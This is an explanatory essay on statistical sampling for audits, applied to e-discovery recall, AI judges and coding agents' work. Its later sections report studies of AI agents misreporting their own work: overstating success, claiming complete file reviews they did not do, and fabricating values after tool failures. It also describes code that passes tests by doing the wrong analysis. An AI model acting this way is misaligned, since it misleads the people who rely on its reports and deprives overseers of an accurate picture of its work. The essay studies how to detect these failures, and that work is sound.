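Estimated recall is 16,000 / 20,600, or 78 percent. A party that used no software had to pass the same kind of test, using a sample of 500 documents its reviewers had marked relevant and 2,500 they had rejected.

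A lawyer who knew the case read all 3,000 documents in one mixed set. She was not to know which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it, because she might otherwise defer to the earlier decision. She also worked for the side that wanted the search to pass, and every relevant document she found among the rejects would lower the search's recall. In a mixed set, she couldn't apply a stricter standard of relevance to the rejects alone. If she was strict with everything, she would also reject some of the documents the search had found, which would offset part of the gain in recall.

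The blinding is imperfect because five of every six documents in the set are rejects, so she can guess that any given document was rejected. The opponent received her coding of every document and copies of the relevant, non-privileged ones the review had missed. But the order did not require copies of the documents she marked irrelevant, so the opponent couldn't check those decisions as the plaintiffs could in *Da Silva Moore*.

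According to the order, a recall of about 70 to 80 percent is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or merely repeated what the opponent already had. This resembles the SEC staff's approach to materiality, in which a percentage is only a first step.

The protocol assumes that the collection was complete before the review began. If lawyers first narrow the collection with keywords, the documents they exclude are in none of the three groups. Suppose the keywords keep 70 percent of the relevant documents and the review finds 80 percent of those. True recall is then 56 percent, but the test would show 80 percent.

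### How far human reviewers agree

Many lawyers used to treat human review of every document as the standard for software to match. Peck called this a myth and cited two studies. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had people and two computer systems redo an earlier review. The systems agreed with the original at least as well as the people did. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack concluded that machine-assisted review could be more accurate than having people read every document, even though people in the assisted reviews read only 1.9 percent of the documents on average.

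The human reviewers in the 2010 study agreed about 70 to 75 percent of the time, but that figure counts the documents both reviewers rejected. Overlap excludes those documents. It is the number both reviewers marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. Cormack and Grossman put the overlap in that study between the original review and the two teams that redid it at only about 0.16. Other comparisons between professionals gave 0.30 to 0.35, and one expert who repeated his own work scored between 0.60 and 0.81.

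A measured recall therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack attributed most disagreement to human error and only 5 percent to borderline documents. Their 2026 paper puts more weight on reviewers' different ideas of what is relevant. A second reading can correct a careless mistake, but two lawyers who interpret a request differently will go on disagreeing.

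### Language models as reviewers

Large language models can now classify documents from written instructions, without labelled examples. In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave tested one such tool, Relativity aiR, on 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive. They compared it with a managed review, in which older software ranked the documents and people decided which were relevant. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the human team had 24 people.

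An expert read a random 1,000 documents and marked 73 relevant. The counts and elusion rates below follow from the published percentages:

| | Language model | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked relevant, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Of the expert's 73, found | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision (share of marked documents that are relevant) | 29% | 39% |
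| Elusion | 1.2% | 2.95% |

The managed review missed more than a third of the relevant documents, yet its elusion was just under the limit in *James v. Cerebras*.

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argued that the headline comparison was unfair because junior reviewers could overrule the older software but not the language model. In the managed review, they rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When the junior reviewers had the final say over both tools, recall was 59.5 percent for the language model and 64 percent for the older software. When each tool's decisions were final, recall was 88 percent for the language model and 97 percent for the older software.

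The 97 percent recall is unimpressive, because the older software had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A random selection of that size would have had a recall of 76 percent. Cormack and Grossman's case has stronger support from another older method, which roughly matched the language model after training on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions. They helped devise that method, so they have an interest in the result. Keeling described his study in *Results Are In* on the website of Relativity, which sells the language model tool. Both papers use one collection and one set of instructions, but the effect of the junior reviewers' rejections is hard to dispute.

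Courts have so far treated review by language models much like older forms of machine review. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a monopolisation case brought by subscribers, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select documents and let Relativity aiR make the final decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and the error rate. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the judge refused because LinkedIn had met the agreed disclosure terms and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444, without identifying a specific deficiency.

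This rule makes things difficult for the opponent, because an elusion sample is the most direct way to find a deficiency. Plaintiffs can sometimes find one in other ways, such as when a third party produces an email that LinkedIn should also have handed over. The judge's concern about expensive side disputes is reasonable, but LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting the counts would probably have cost it little.

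ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the ruling does not bind other courts. Some judges have asked for more. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that in June 2025 a court let Uber check samples of opposing lawyers' decisions about which social media material was relevant. Parties can also negotiate for validation figures at the start, as they did in *James v. Cerebras*.

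### An agreement figure that leaves out recall

Researchers also use language models to discard documents in literature searches. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, built a tool to screen 8,482 documents for a review of how the aviation industry tests software. They drew a random sample of 368 and compared the model's votes with their own. They report 96 percent agreement on irrelevant documents, though their abstract gives 90 percent.

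The researchers measured what share of the documents they rejected the model also rejected. The result shows that the tool can save people from reading a lot of irrelevant material, which was the aim. But the measure doesn't capture how much relevant material the tool loses, because a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent. In an earlier test on 58 documents, the final version had the highest agreement with the researchers on rejections but matched none of their "yes" votes.

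A more generous reading of the 96 percent is that 96 percent of the model's rejections were correct. About 218 of the 5,447 documents it rejected in the full run would then be relevant. It accepted 224 documents, so even if all of those were relevant, recall would be at most 51 percent.

The tool also failed to obtain 2,798 documents. Some blocked downloads produced files containing only an error message, which the model often rejected as irrelevant. The researchers could estimate recall by reading a random sample of the rejected documents without seeing the model's votes, and by trying to obtain the missing documents separately.

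*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) measured recall in literature screening. In 46 of 54 tests, language models missed more than half of the relevant papers, and recall ranged from zero to 86 percent. Some of the models were small and are now dated, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. But the wide range is a good reason to measure recall on each new task.

### When one document decides the case

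Recall counts every relevant document equally, but one email in which an executive admits to the conduct at issue can matter more than thousands of routine ones. If that email is among a million discarded documents, a random sample of 1,500 has a 0.15 percent chance of including it. Auditors can give large items a higher chance of selection because the ledger records their value, but documents have no recorded value, and the classifier has already scored this email as irrelevant.

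Courts treat the duty to search as proportionate, weighing the cost of further searching against its likely benefit, the amount at stake and the parties' resources. Peck wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify a search of three million emails as complete, and that the federal rules do not require perfection. He thought the software might need retraining if a highly important document turned up in the final sample, but that a few documents that added nothing new might not matter.

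This is a reasonable way to limit cost, and a full manual review would also miss decisive documents. But finding no important document in a sample is weak evidence that none exists. If all six relevant documents in the example are routine, up to 39 percent of the missed relevant documents, or more than 1,500, could still be important at 95 percent confidence (0.61⁶ is about 5 percent).

Lawyers can improve their chances of finding relevant documents among the discards by also searching for particular people, dates and events, but they need to know what to look for. HealthSouth's accountants called their false entries "dirt", so a search for "fraud" could have missed the most important emails.

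## Combining a model's predictions with a human sample

In the document reviews, lawyers let a machine sort the documents, then used a sample read by humans to estimate what it had missed. A checker can also use the machine's verdicts on the items nobody reads. She averages the verdicts over every item, then corrects that average for the errors she finds in a random sample. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the machine is inaccurate, and it is more precise than an estimate from the human sample alone if the machine is good.

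### From ledgers to AI judges

Auditors already do this in difference estimation, where they use the recorded balance as a prediction, usually a very good one, of the correct balance.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the output of a machine-learning model in place of the recorded balance. To estimate an average, they calculate

estimate = average prediction for all items + average of (correct value − prediction) in the sample

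They acknowledged that, for averages, this is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the formula to survey statisticians in 1976 and credits the newer work mainly with extending it to other kinds of estimates and providing convenient software.

Suppose an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' work, passes 9,500 of 10,000 outputs. Humans check 400 at random and find that the judge wrongly passed 22 and wrongly failed 2. Then

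correction = (2 − 22) / 400 = −5 points

corrected pass rate = 95% − 5 points = 90%

The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. Each is −1 for a wrong pass, +1 for a wrong fail and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 24/400 − 0.05², or 0.0575. The variance of the judge's own verdicts is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. At 95 percent confidence,

margin = 1.96 × √(0.0575/400 + 0.0475/10,000) = 2.4 points

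The second term treats the 10,000 outputs as a sample of everything the system might produce.

If humans passed 360 of the 400, their sample alone would also give 90 percent, with a margin of 2.9 points. Without the judge, they would need to check about 600 outputs to reach a margin of 2.4 points, so the judge saves about 200 checks. The judge's verdicts alone would have given 95 percent, which is five points too high, with a misleadingly narrow margin of 0.4 points.

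The judge helps correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose that, by chance, the judge had passed 388 of the 400 sampled outputs, or 97 percent. With the same 24 errors, the human sample alone would give a pass rate of 92 percent because it contained too many easy cases. The corrected estimate would still be 90 percent because it starts from the judge's pass rate for all 10,000 outputs.

### When the judge saves more work

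The saving is modest because this judge is only slightly more accurate than one that passes everything. It agreed with the humans on 94 percent of the sample, compared with 90 percent for passing every output, and it caught only 18 of the 40 bad outputs. If it had passed only four bad outputs and flagged only four good ones, the margin would have been 1.5 points, about what 1,500 human checks would give.

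Combining predictions with a human sample helps much more with ledgers than with AI outputs. Customers' balances may range from a few hundred dollars to hundreds of thousands, and the recorded figures predict nearly all of that variation. When 90 percent of AI outputs pass, the outcomes don't vary much, and a judge can reduce the margin of error a lot only if it reliably identifies the 10 percent that fail.

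If a useless judge passed a random 95 percent of outputs, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its margin would be 3.7 points, compared with about 2.9 if the checker ignored the judge. PPI++, a later version of the method, therefore weights the judge's verdicts based on how well they track the human ones. For a useless judge the best weight is near zero, which removes the increase in the margin. In the main example the best weight is about 0.8, which hardly changes the margin.

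If the humans find no errors in the judge's verdicts, the margin of error is close to zero, as it is when auditors use difference estimation on a sample with no errors. But 400 checks without a disagreement show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the judge's error rate is at most about 0.75 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give intervals that do not depend on the approximation behind this margin.

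The judge must not have learned from the same human checks that are used to correct it. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states that, in official surveys, the difference estimator is unbiased however poor the predictions are, if the method that made them does not depend on the sample. A developer who adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 human verdicts needs a new sample or a version of the method designed for using the same sample twice.

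Another mistake is to use one correction for two systems when each needs its own. Suppose the judge gives system A 90 percent and system B 93 percent, but overrates A by 2 points and B by 8, so the true rates are 88 and 85 percent. A checker who pools her samples and subtracts the average error of 5 points from both gets 85 percent for A and 88 percent for B, and wrongly picks B. As Mozer shows, more human checks do not reduce this bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem when evaluators use one calibration of an AI judge for several models.

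### Betting against a claimed misstatement

The pass rate counts all outputs equally, but an auditor cares more about large entries and wants to stop checking once she has learned enough. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a method for both needs, with funding from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. They adapted it from election audits, in which officials check random ballots until they have strong evidence about the announced result.

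The auditor wants to know what fraction of the ledger's value is misstated. Each item contributes its share of the recorded value multiplied by its tainting. With three invoices, the calculation might be:

| Invoice | Share of value | Tainting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 6% |
| B | 30% | 0.4 | 12% |
| C | 10% | 0.2 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

She chooses the interval width she needs, perhaps 5 percentage points, and a confidence level. She then draws items one at a time without replacement. To estimate the total from a single draw, she divides the item's contribution by its chance of selection. If she selects in proportion to value, as in monetary-unit sampling, her first draw gives an estimate of 10, 40 or 20 percent, and the average over many first draws would be 20 percent.

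She would do better to select invoices in proportion to their contributions, with chances of 30, 60 and 10 percent. Any draw would then give exactly 20 percent (for example, 6% / 0.3). She can't do this without knowing the taintings, but an AI system might predict them from the documents. She could then select in proportion to value times predicted tainting. The researchers use this rule only when the predictions are sure to be within a known percentage of the truth. Without that guarantee, a false invoice could have a predicted tainting of zero and therefore no chance of selection.

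To turn the draws into an interval, the auditor places imaginary bets against every possible answer. Take the claim that 5 percent of the value is misstated. She starts with $1 and chooses a stake before each draw. The draw then multiplies her money by

1 + stake × (estimate from the draw − misstatement that should remain under the claim)

A negative stake wins when she finds less misstatement than the claim implies. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If she reaches $20, she rejects the claim. The claims she has not rejected make up a 95 percent confidence interval.

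In a very large ledger, the largest bet the auditor can make against the 5 percent claim multiplies her money by 1/0.95 for each clean dollar she draws. She passes $20 after 59 clean dollars, almost the same as the 60 selections in monetary-unit sampling, but a single wholly false dollar would leave her with nothing. If she staked half as much, she would lose only half her money on a wholly false dollar, but she would need 116 clean dollars to pass $20. Shekhar and colleagues choose each stake from the results of earlier draws.

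The auditor stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough. She can also narrow it by using the fact that the total misstatement is at least what she has already found, and at most that amount plus all the value she has not examined. These limits help most when a few items hold most of the value.

Predictions of unknown quality can still help the auditor after she draws an invoice. If the invoice's predicted tainting is higher than the average she would expect from a draw, and the predictions have been right so far, her estimate from this draw is probably too high, so she adjusts it down. These adjustments average out to zero even if the predictions are poor, so they cannot bias the result. She sets their size by how well the predictions have matched the taintings she has already established. If the two are unrelated, the adjustments shrink toward zero and she loses little by trying them.

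### Tests on artificial errors

Shekhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated ledgers that mixed large and small items. Selecting items by value gave narrower intervals than giving every item an equal chance. With equal chances and without the arithmetic limits, the auditor ended up checking every item. Selecting by both value and predicted tainting reduced the number of checks further when the predictions were within 10 percent of the truth. The researchers used less reliable predictions only to adjust the estimates. This greatly reduced the number of checks when the predictions were closely related to the taintings, but helped less as the relationship weakened.

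They also treated house prices from King County, Washington, as recorded transactions. They generated most of the misstatements with one machine-learning model and trained others to predict them. The predictions correlated with the true taintings at 0.71 in one test and 0.82 in another, and the better predictions saved more checks.

These tests support the mathematics but are weak evidence about real audits. The artificial errors followed from a house's size and condition, which makes them easier for a model to learn than spotting a forged invoice. Nobody in the simulation was trying to deceive the model, either.

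### Looking at the results early

The intervals that the auditor calculates after each draw form a confidence sequence. She can be 95 percent confident that all of them contain the true figure, so she can check the result after every draw and stop whenever she likes. An ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Each time she extends the sample and recalculates an ordinary interval, the risk of error grows, as it did for the doubled monetary-unit sample. If she kept testing a true claim this way indefinitely, she would eventually reject it.

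A confidence sequence also lets her use early results to decide what to examine next, send items to colleagues in batches, or resume an audit that ended without a clear answer. But the interval is usually wider than a fixed sample of the same size would give.

Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI systems and their data. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions to choose which records in a dataset a human should verify, and it typically reached its target precision with substantially fewer checks than competing methods. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), several AI judges grade every item in a stream, and a program sets the chance that a human will grade it too. After an initial period, this chance varies from item to item, but it is always known, so the program can correct for it.

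### Searching for the worst group

A checker may care less about average performance than about whether the system fails badly on some kinds of case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses bets to test the claim that a system meets a minimum accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of cases. The auditor can choose groups however she likes, even on a hunch.

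The researchers tried this on a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Humans had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the human labels 88 percent of the time overall, with a range of 58 to 100 percent across categories. The researchers set the minimum agreement at 83 percent. Their automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on notes and questions from those with low agreement.

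Suppose an auditor suspects that accuracy in a group is only 60 percent. She can bet so that each error multiplies her money by 0.40/0.17, or 2.4, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. If she is right, she will typically reach $20 after about 20 checks. Zhou and colleagues also report that they could sometimes reach a conclusion from their tests with as few as 20 observations.

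But these checks cannot show how accurate the system is on average, because the auditor deliberately looked for bad cases and does not know how likely each one was to be selected. A pass is also limited evidence. In another experiment, auditors who followed preset sampling plans often missed a failing group that the researchers had planted, and passed the system.

### Checking the answers a model is unsure about

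Many language models can give a confidence level with each answer. Checking the answers with the lowest confidence first finds more errors, but it distorts the estimated error rate if the checker treats those answers as a random sample.

Suppose a model gives 9,000 confident answers, of which 5 percent are wrong, and 1,000 unsure ones, of which 40 percent are wrong. The true error rate is 8.5 percent. A checker who examines 300 unsure answers and 100 confident ones should expect to find 125 errors. If she divides that by the 400 answers she checked, she overestimates the error rate at 31 percent. If she corrects all the unsure answers and assumes the rest are right, she underestimates the remaining errors and leaves 450 of the original 850 uncorrected.

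She can get an unbiased estimate by sampling at random within each group and weighting the two error rates by the size of the group: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. The way she divides her 400 checks then affects only the precision:

| Confident answers checked | Unsure answers checked | Errors she should expect to find | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 125 | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 200 | 90 | 2.8 points |
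| 320 | 80 | 48 | 2.4 points |
| 360 | 40 | 34 | 2.5 points |
| Random sample of all answers | | 34 | 2.7 points |

She should spend most of her time on the low-confidence answers if she wants to fix errors. But for estimating the error rate, that plan is worse than ignoring confidence, because she learns too little about the 9,000 high-confidence answers.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real model outputs. It simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5 percent of which were correct. With 200 human checks, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points when the checks were divided equally among confidence levels and 2.46 points when they were divided in proportion to the number of answers at each level. A simple random sample would have a typical error of about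 2.8 points, so using confidence helped only a little, and only with the proportional division.

The weighting works even if the model is overconfident, since the checker uses confidence only to form the groups. But the groups have to differ in accuracy. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reports 80 percent confidence in every answer and is right 80 percent of the time, with all its errors caused by confusing minutes with hours. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for finding the errors. A checker who grouped the answers by whether they involved converting time would find the errors quickly.

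### How often an AI judge pays for itself

Choi and colleagues also asked when an AI judge saves human work. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each of two sets of questions. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairs on the text questions and in none on the questions with images.

An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84 percent of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80 percent of the time. Using Claude as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Even in the six favourable pairs, using the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

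These results are partly due to the correction the researchers chose, which differs from the difference estimator. It uses the share of good outputs that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it passes. In the example with 400 human checks, these are 358/360, or 99.4 percent, and 22/40, or 55 percent. The corrected pass rate is

(95% − 55%) / (99.4% − 55%) = 90%

The estimate is the same, but its margin of error is about 3.9 points using the variance formula in Choi and colleagues' paper, compared with 2.4 for the difference estimator and 2.9 for the human sample alone. The correction is imprecise because the 55 percent figure comes from only 40 bad outputs.

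*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that in large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction. Choi and colleagues' count of 6 in 56 therefore probably understates how often a judge can help. On the other hand, they assumed the checker could obtain the best mixture of good and bad outputs for testing the judge, and left out the work of finding them. A checker can find out whether a judge helps with her own task by comparing the margins with and without it, using human checks she has to make anyway.

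### Conditions for a valid estimate

The checker has to know each item's chance of selection, and every item must have a nonzero chance if the sample is used to estimate the whole population. The simplest way to ensure this is to have a computer draw the sample and record the probabilities. A reviewer who replaces a long, tedious output with a shorter one changes those probabilities without knowing by how much.

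The human labels also have to be right. Suppose the humans recognise every good output but pass a fifth of the bad ones. If the true pass rate is 90 percent, they will report 92 percent, and checking more outputs will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if experts have measured the humans' error rates on a separate set. Without that measurement, the checker cannot recover the true rate. As in the Broiler Chicken protocol, human checkers should not see the machine's verdict before giving their own, because the correction will miss any error that both accept.

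The methods whose guarantees hold for any sample size need a limit on how wrong one item can be. Shekhar and colleagues assume, as in monetary-unit sampling, that no tainting exceeds 1, which excludes badly understated items. Scoring each AI output as a pass or a fail meets this condition, but then a rare, severe error counts no more than a minor one.

Finally, the items must stay the same during the audit. If a developer updates the system after 200 of the 400 checks, the sample mixes outputs from two systems. A checker can prevent records from being swapped, as allegedly happened at HealthSouth, by saving a copy of all the outputs and the judge's verdicts before anyone knows which ones she will draw.

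## Checking a sample of coding agents' work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by how many pull requests each engineer got merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer, among the 564 who were active in at least three months, was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90 percent of the new pull requests as AI-authored. Its main tool by then was a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own.

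The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
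| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Review is thin outside this company too. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), open-source projects close most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He et al. took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warned that such measures miss many defects.

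A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of defects that someone notices and reverts

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 4 percent have a defect, and people notice and revert half of those. The company reverts 20 changes, or 2 percent, and another 20 defects stay in the code. A year later it merges 3,100 changes a month and 8 percent have a defect, but fewer people read the code, and they notice and revert only a quarter of the defective changes. That is 62 reverts, still 2 percent, and 186 defects stay in the code.

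Developers may also repair a bad change without reverting it. He et al. looked for such repairs by counting bug fixes that the same developer opened in the same repository within a week. Fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored changes than after others, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. This is reassuring about mistakes that surface quickly, but not about security flaws that nobody has exploited, since those lead to neither a revert nor a fix.

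To estimate the true defect rate, someone has to examine a random sample of merged changes, including those that nobody has complained about.

### What to sample

A checker can sample single actions (such as one command the agent ran), changes, or whole tasks (everything the agent did in response to a request).

Individual actions are quick to judge, but a thousand actions from ten tasks are much weaker evidence than a thousand from a thousand tasks, because one early misunderstanding can spoil every later action in the same task. Changes are convenient because the company already approves work in that form, but two changes can each look fine and be dangerous together, as when one removes a safety check that the other was supposed to replace. Whole tasks take longest to examine, but they are the best unit for finding omissions. The checker starts from what the user asked for and looks for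 it in the agent's work, as an auditor starts from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that AI laboratories be audited by an even larger unit of work, the "contribution". This is a piece of research or engineering with a single purpose, such as a change to how a model is trained, and it may include hundreds of agent runs. Independent auditors would select a contribution and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and after repeated failures their organizational unit would lose its authority to release products.

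Bodkin and colleagues describe this as sampling, but their auditors would pick contributions that look important. Auditors can't project results from hand-picked items onto the rest, so a laboratory that wanted a failure rate for all its work would also have to select some contributions at random. A team can also understand its work well and still miss a flaw in it.

The sensible plan for most companies is probably to sample tasks to find omissions and to sample changes to find mistakes. They can then examine individual actions where an agent has dangerous permissions, such as the ability to delete customer records.

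### What replaces the dollar

In monetary-unit sampling, an item's recorded value sets its chance of selection and limits how much it can be overstated. A code change has no recorded value, and its line count is a poor substitute because a one-line change to a password check can do more harm than a thousand lines of documentation.

Exposure is a better weight. It reflects how many people use the code and what data and systems the code can reach. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes and 100 of them affect logins or payments. If the checker gives each of those a weight of 100 and every other change a weight of 1, her 60 selections divide roughly like this:

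| Kind of change | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Expected selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and payments | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 | 30 |

With equal chances, she would expect to select fewer than one of the 100 sensitive changes.

Poor weights don't bias her estimate of the defect rate if she corrects for the unequal chances of selection, but they do make any upper bound on harm unreliable. A change with a weight of 1 might accidentally publish the password to the payment system and cause far more than one unit of harm. Such a change resembles an understated debt, where the error can be much larger than the recorded value.

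A company can make exposure a real limit on the harm a mistake can do by restricting what a program can access. If a program runs without a network connection or customer data, a mistake in it can't leak that data. The checker should base her weights on such restrictions rather than on the agent's own estimate of how risky its change is.

### Passing the test with the wrong analysis

A software test compares a program's output with an expected value, so a pass rate works much like an analytical procedure. An auditor at WorldCom who expected line costs of 42 percent found 42 percent, although the entries behind the figure were false. Similarly, a program can pass a test by returning the expected value for the wrong reason.

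Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, measured how often this happens. They had language models write programs to answer questions about electricity grids, and accepted a program if it ran and returned a number that matched a reference answer. They then audited 610 accepted outputs to check whether each program had done the requested analysis. Some had used the wrong network, left out a change the user asked for, or read the answer from the wrong table. For example, if closing one power line barely affects the voltage in a distant town, a program that skips that step can still return a voltage close enough to pass.

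The main estimate comes from 375 usable outputs from openly available models that had the researchers' full set of aids. About 18.5 percent of accepted programs had done the wrong analysis, with a 95 percent interval of 15.1 to 22.0 percent. At that rate, a system that passed 60 percent of its tasks would have done about 49 percent of them properly. The share of accepted programs with the wrong analysis was 45 percent for the smallest models and 15 percent for the strongest group.

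The rate was 22.4 percent in the raw sample and 18.5 percent after weighting. The researchers weighted the results because they had deliberately oversampled outputs from the smallest models, which made up 15 percent of the sample but only 2 percent of all accepted outputs.

They also tried two safeguards that took less work. Requiring a match ten times as close would have rejected about two in five of the wrong analyses and fewer than 2 percent of the right ones. A set of automatic checks, which re-ran each program and recorded what it did, caught about nine in ten wrong analyses, but fewer than half of the programs it flagged were wrong. The researchers also examined the 278 programs that the checks had not flagged and found 14 wrong, an elusion of 5 percent.

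These programs each returned a single number. Ordinary software usually has to pass many tests, so its false acceptance rate could be different. The risk of false acceptance grows if the agent also writes the tests, because the expected values then come from the same source as the work. A company can at least keep some tests that the agent can't read or edit.

Wu and colleagues would allow spot checks for routine analyses once a site has validated the system locally. For critical work, such as settings for grid protection equipment, they want an expert to review every output. This division is reasonable because it depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do, whereas a pass rate counts every answer equally.

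### Agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what it changed and tested. This summary has the same role as management's written representations in an audit. Several studies have compared such summaries with records of what the agents did.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew reports at random from real conversations between developers and agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 percent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

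The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent said it had repaired a database's start-up. It had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user discovered this only when the same errors came back.

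Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a controlled test. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to handle, and to explain how they had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. The 1,140 runs divided as follows:

| What happened | Runs | Share |
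|---|---|---|
| Agent read every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

By these counts, an agent's claim to have read every file is weak evidence that it did. Even if every agent that read all the files said so, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47 percent, would be true. Before reading the report, a user could already expect a complete review 32 percent of the time. The false claims also concealed worse reviews, because the agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

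Among runs with unread files, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Another AI system reading the report may not catch the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. In one of its benchmarks, agents that announced the end of their work claimed success in 75.8 percent of the tasks they failed.

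A checker has even less reason to rely on an agent's summary than an auditor has to rely on a manager's written representation. A manager who signs a false one risks prison or a ruined career, and an agent faces no comparable penalty. But the checker may have a complete log of the agent's commands and their results, which an auditor never has for a manager. Smyth and colleagues could tell from such logs which files had reached each agent, without judging the agent's honesty or intentions.

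Software can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks a report's claims against the log. On 419 reports, it scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a simple request. The log has to come from software the agent can't alter, for the same reason that an auditor wants replies directly from the bank. Even then, the log can prove that the agent opened a file, but not that the agent understood it.

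Reports can mislead by omission too. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests for this by comparing how well questions about the state of a task can be answered from the agent's report and from the execution record.

Some misreporting is easy to reduce. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed to return a value. In 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the instructions, the agents made up a value or a reason for withholding it. Adding one sentence that told agents how to report the failure cut the rate of fabrication roughly tenfold.

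### When errors do not add up

An agent's errors have no common unit, so a checker needs a separate limit for each kind of error. These limits determine how much she has to check.

After *n* random checks with no failures, her upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, where 3 is the zero-error factor from monetary-unit sampling. Turning the formula around gives the number of clean checks she needs:

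| Kind of error | Highest acceptable rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading comment | 5% | 60 |
| Feature that works incorrectly | 1% | 300 |
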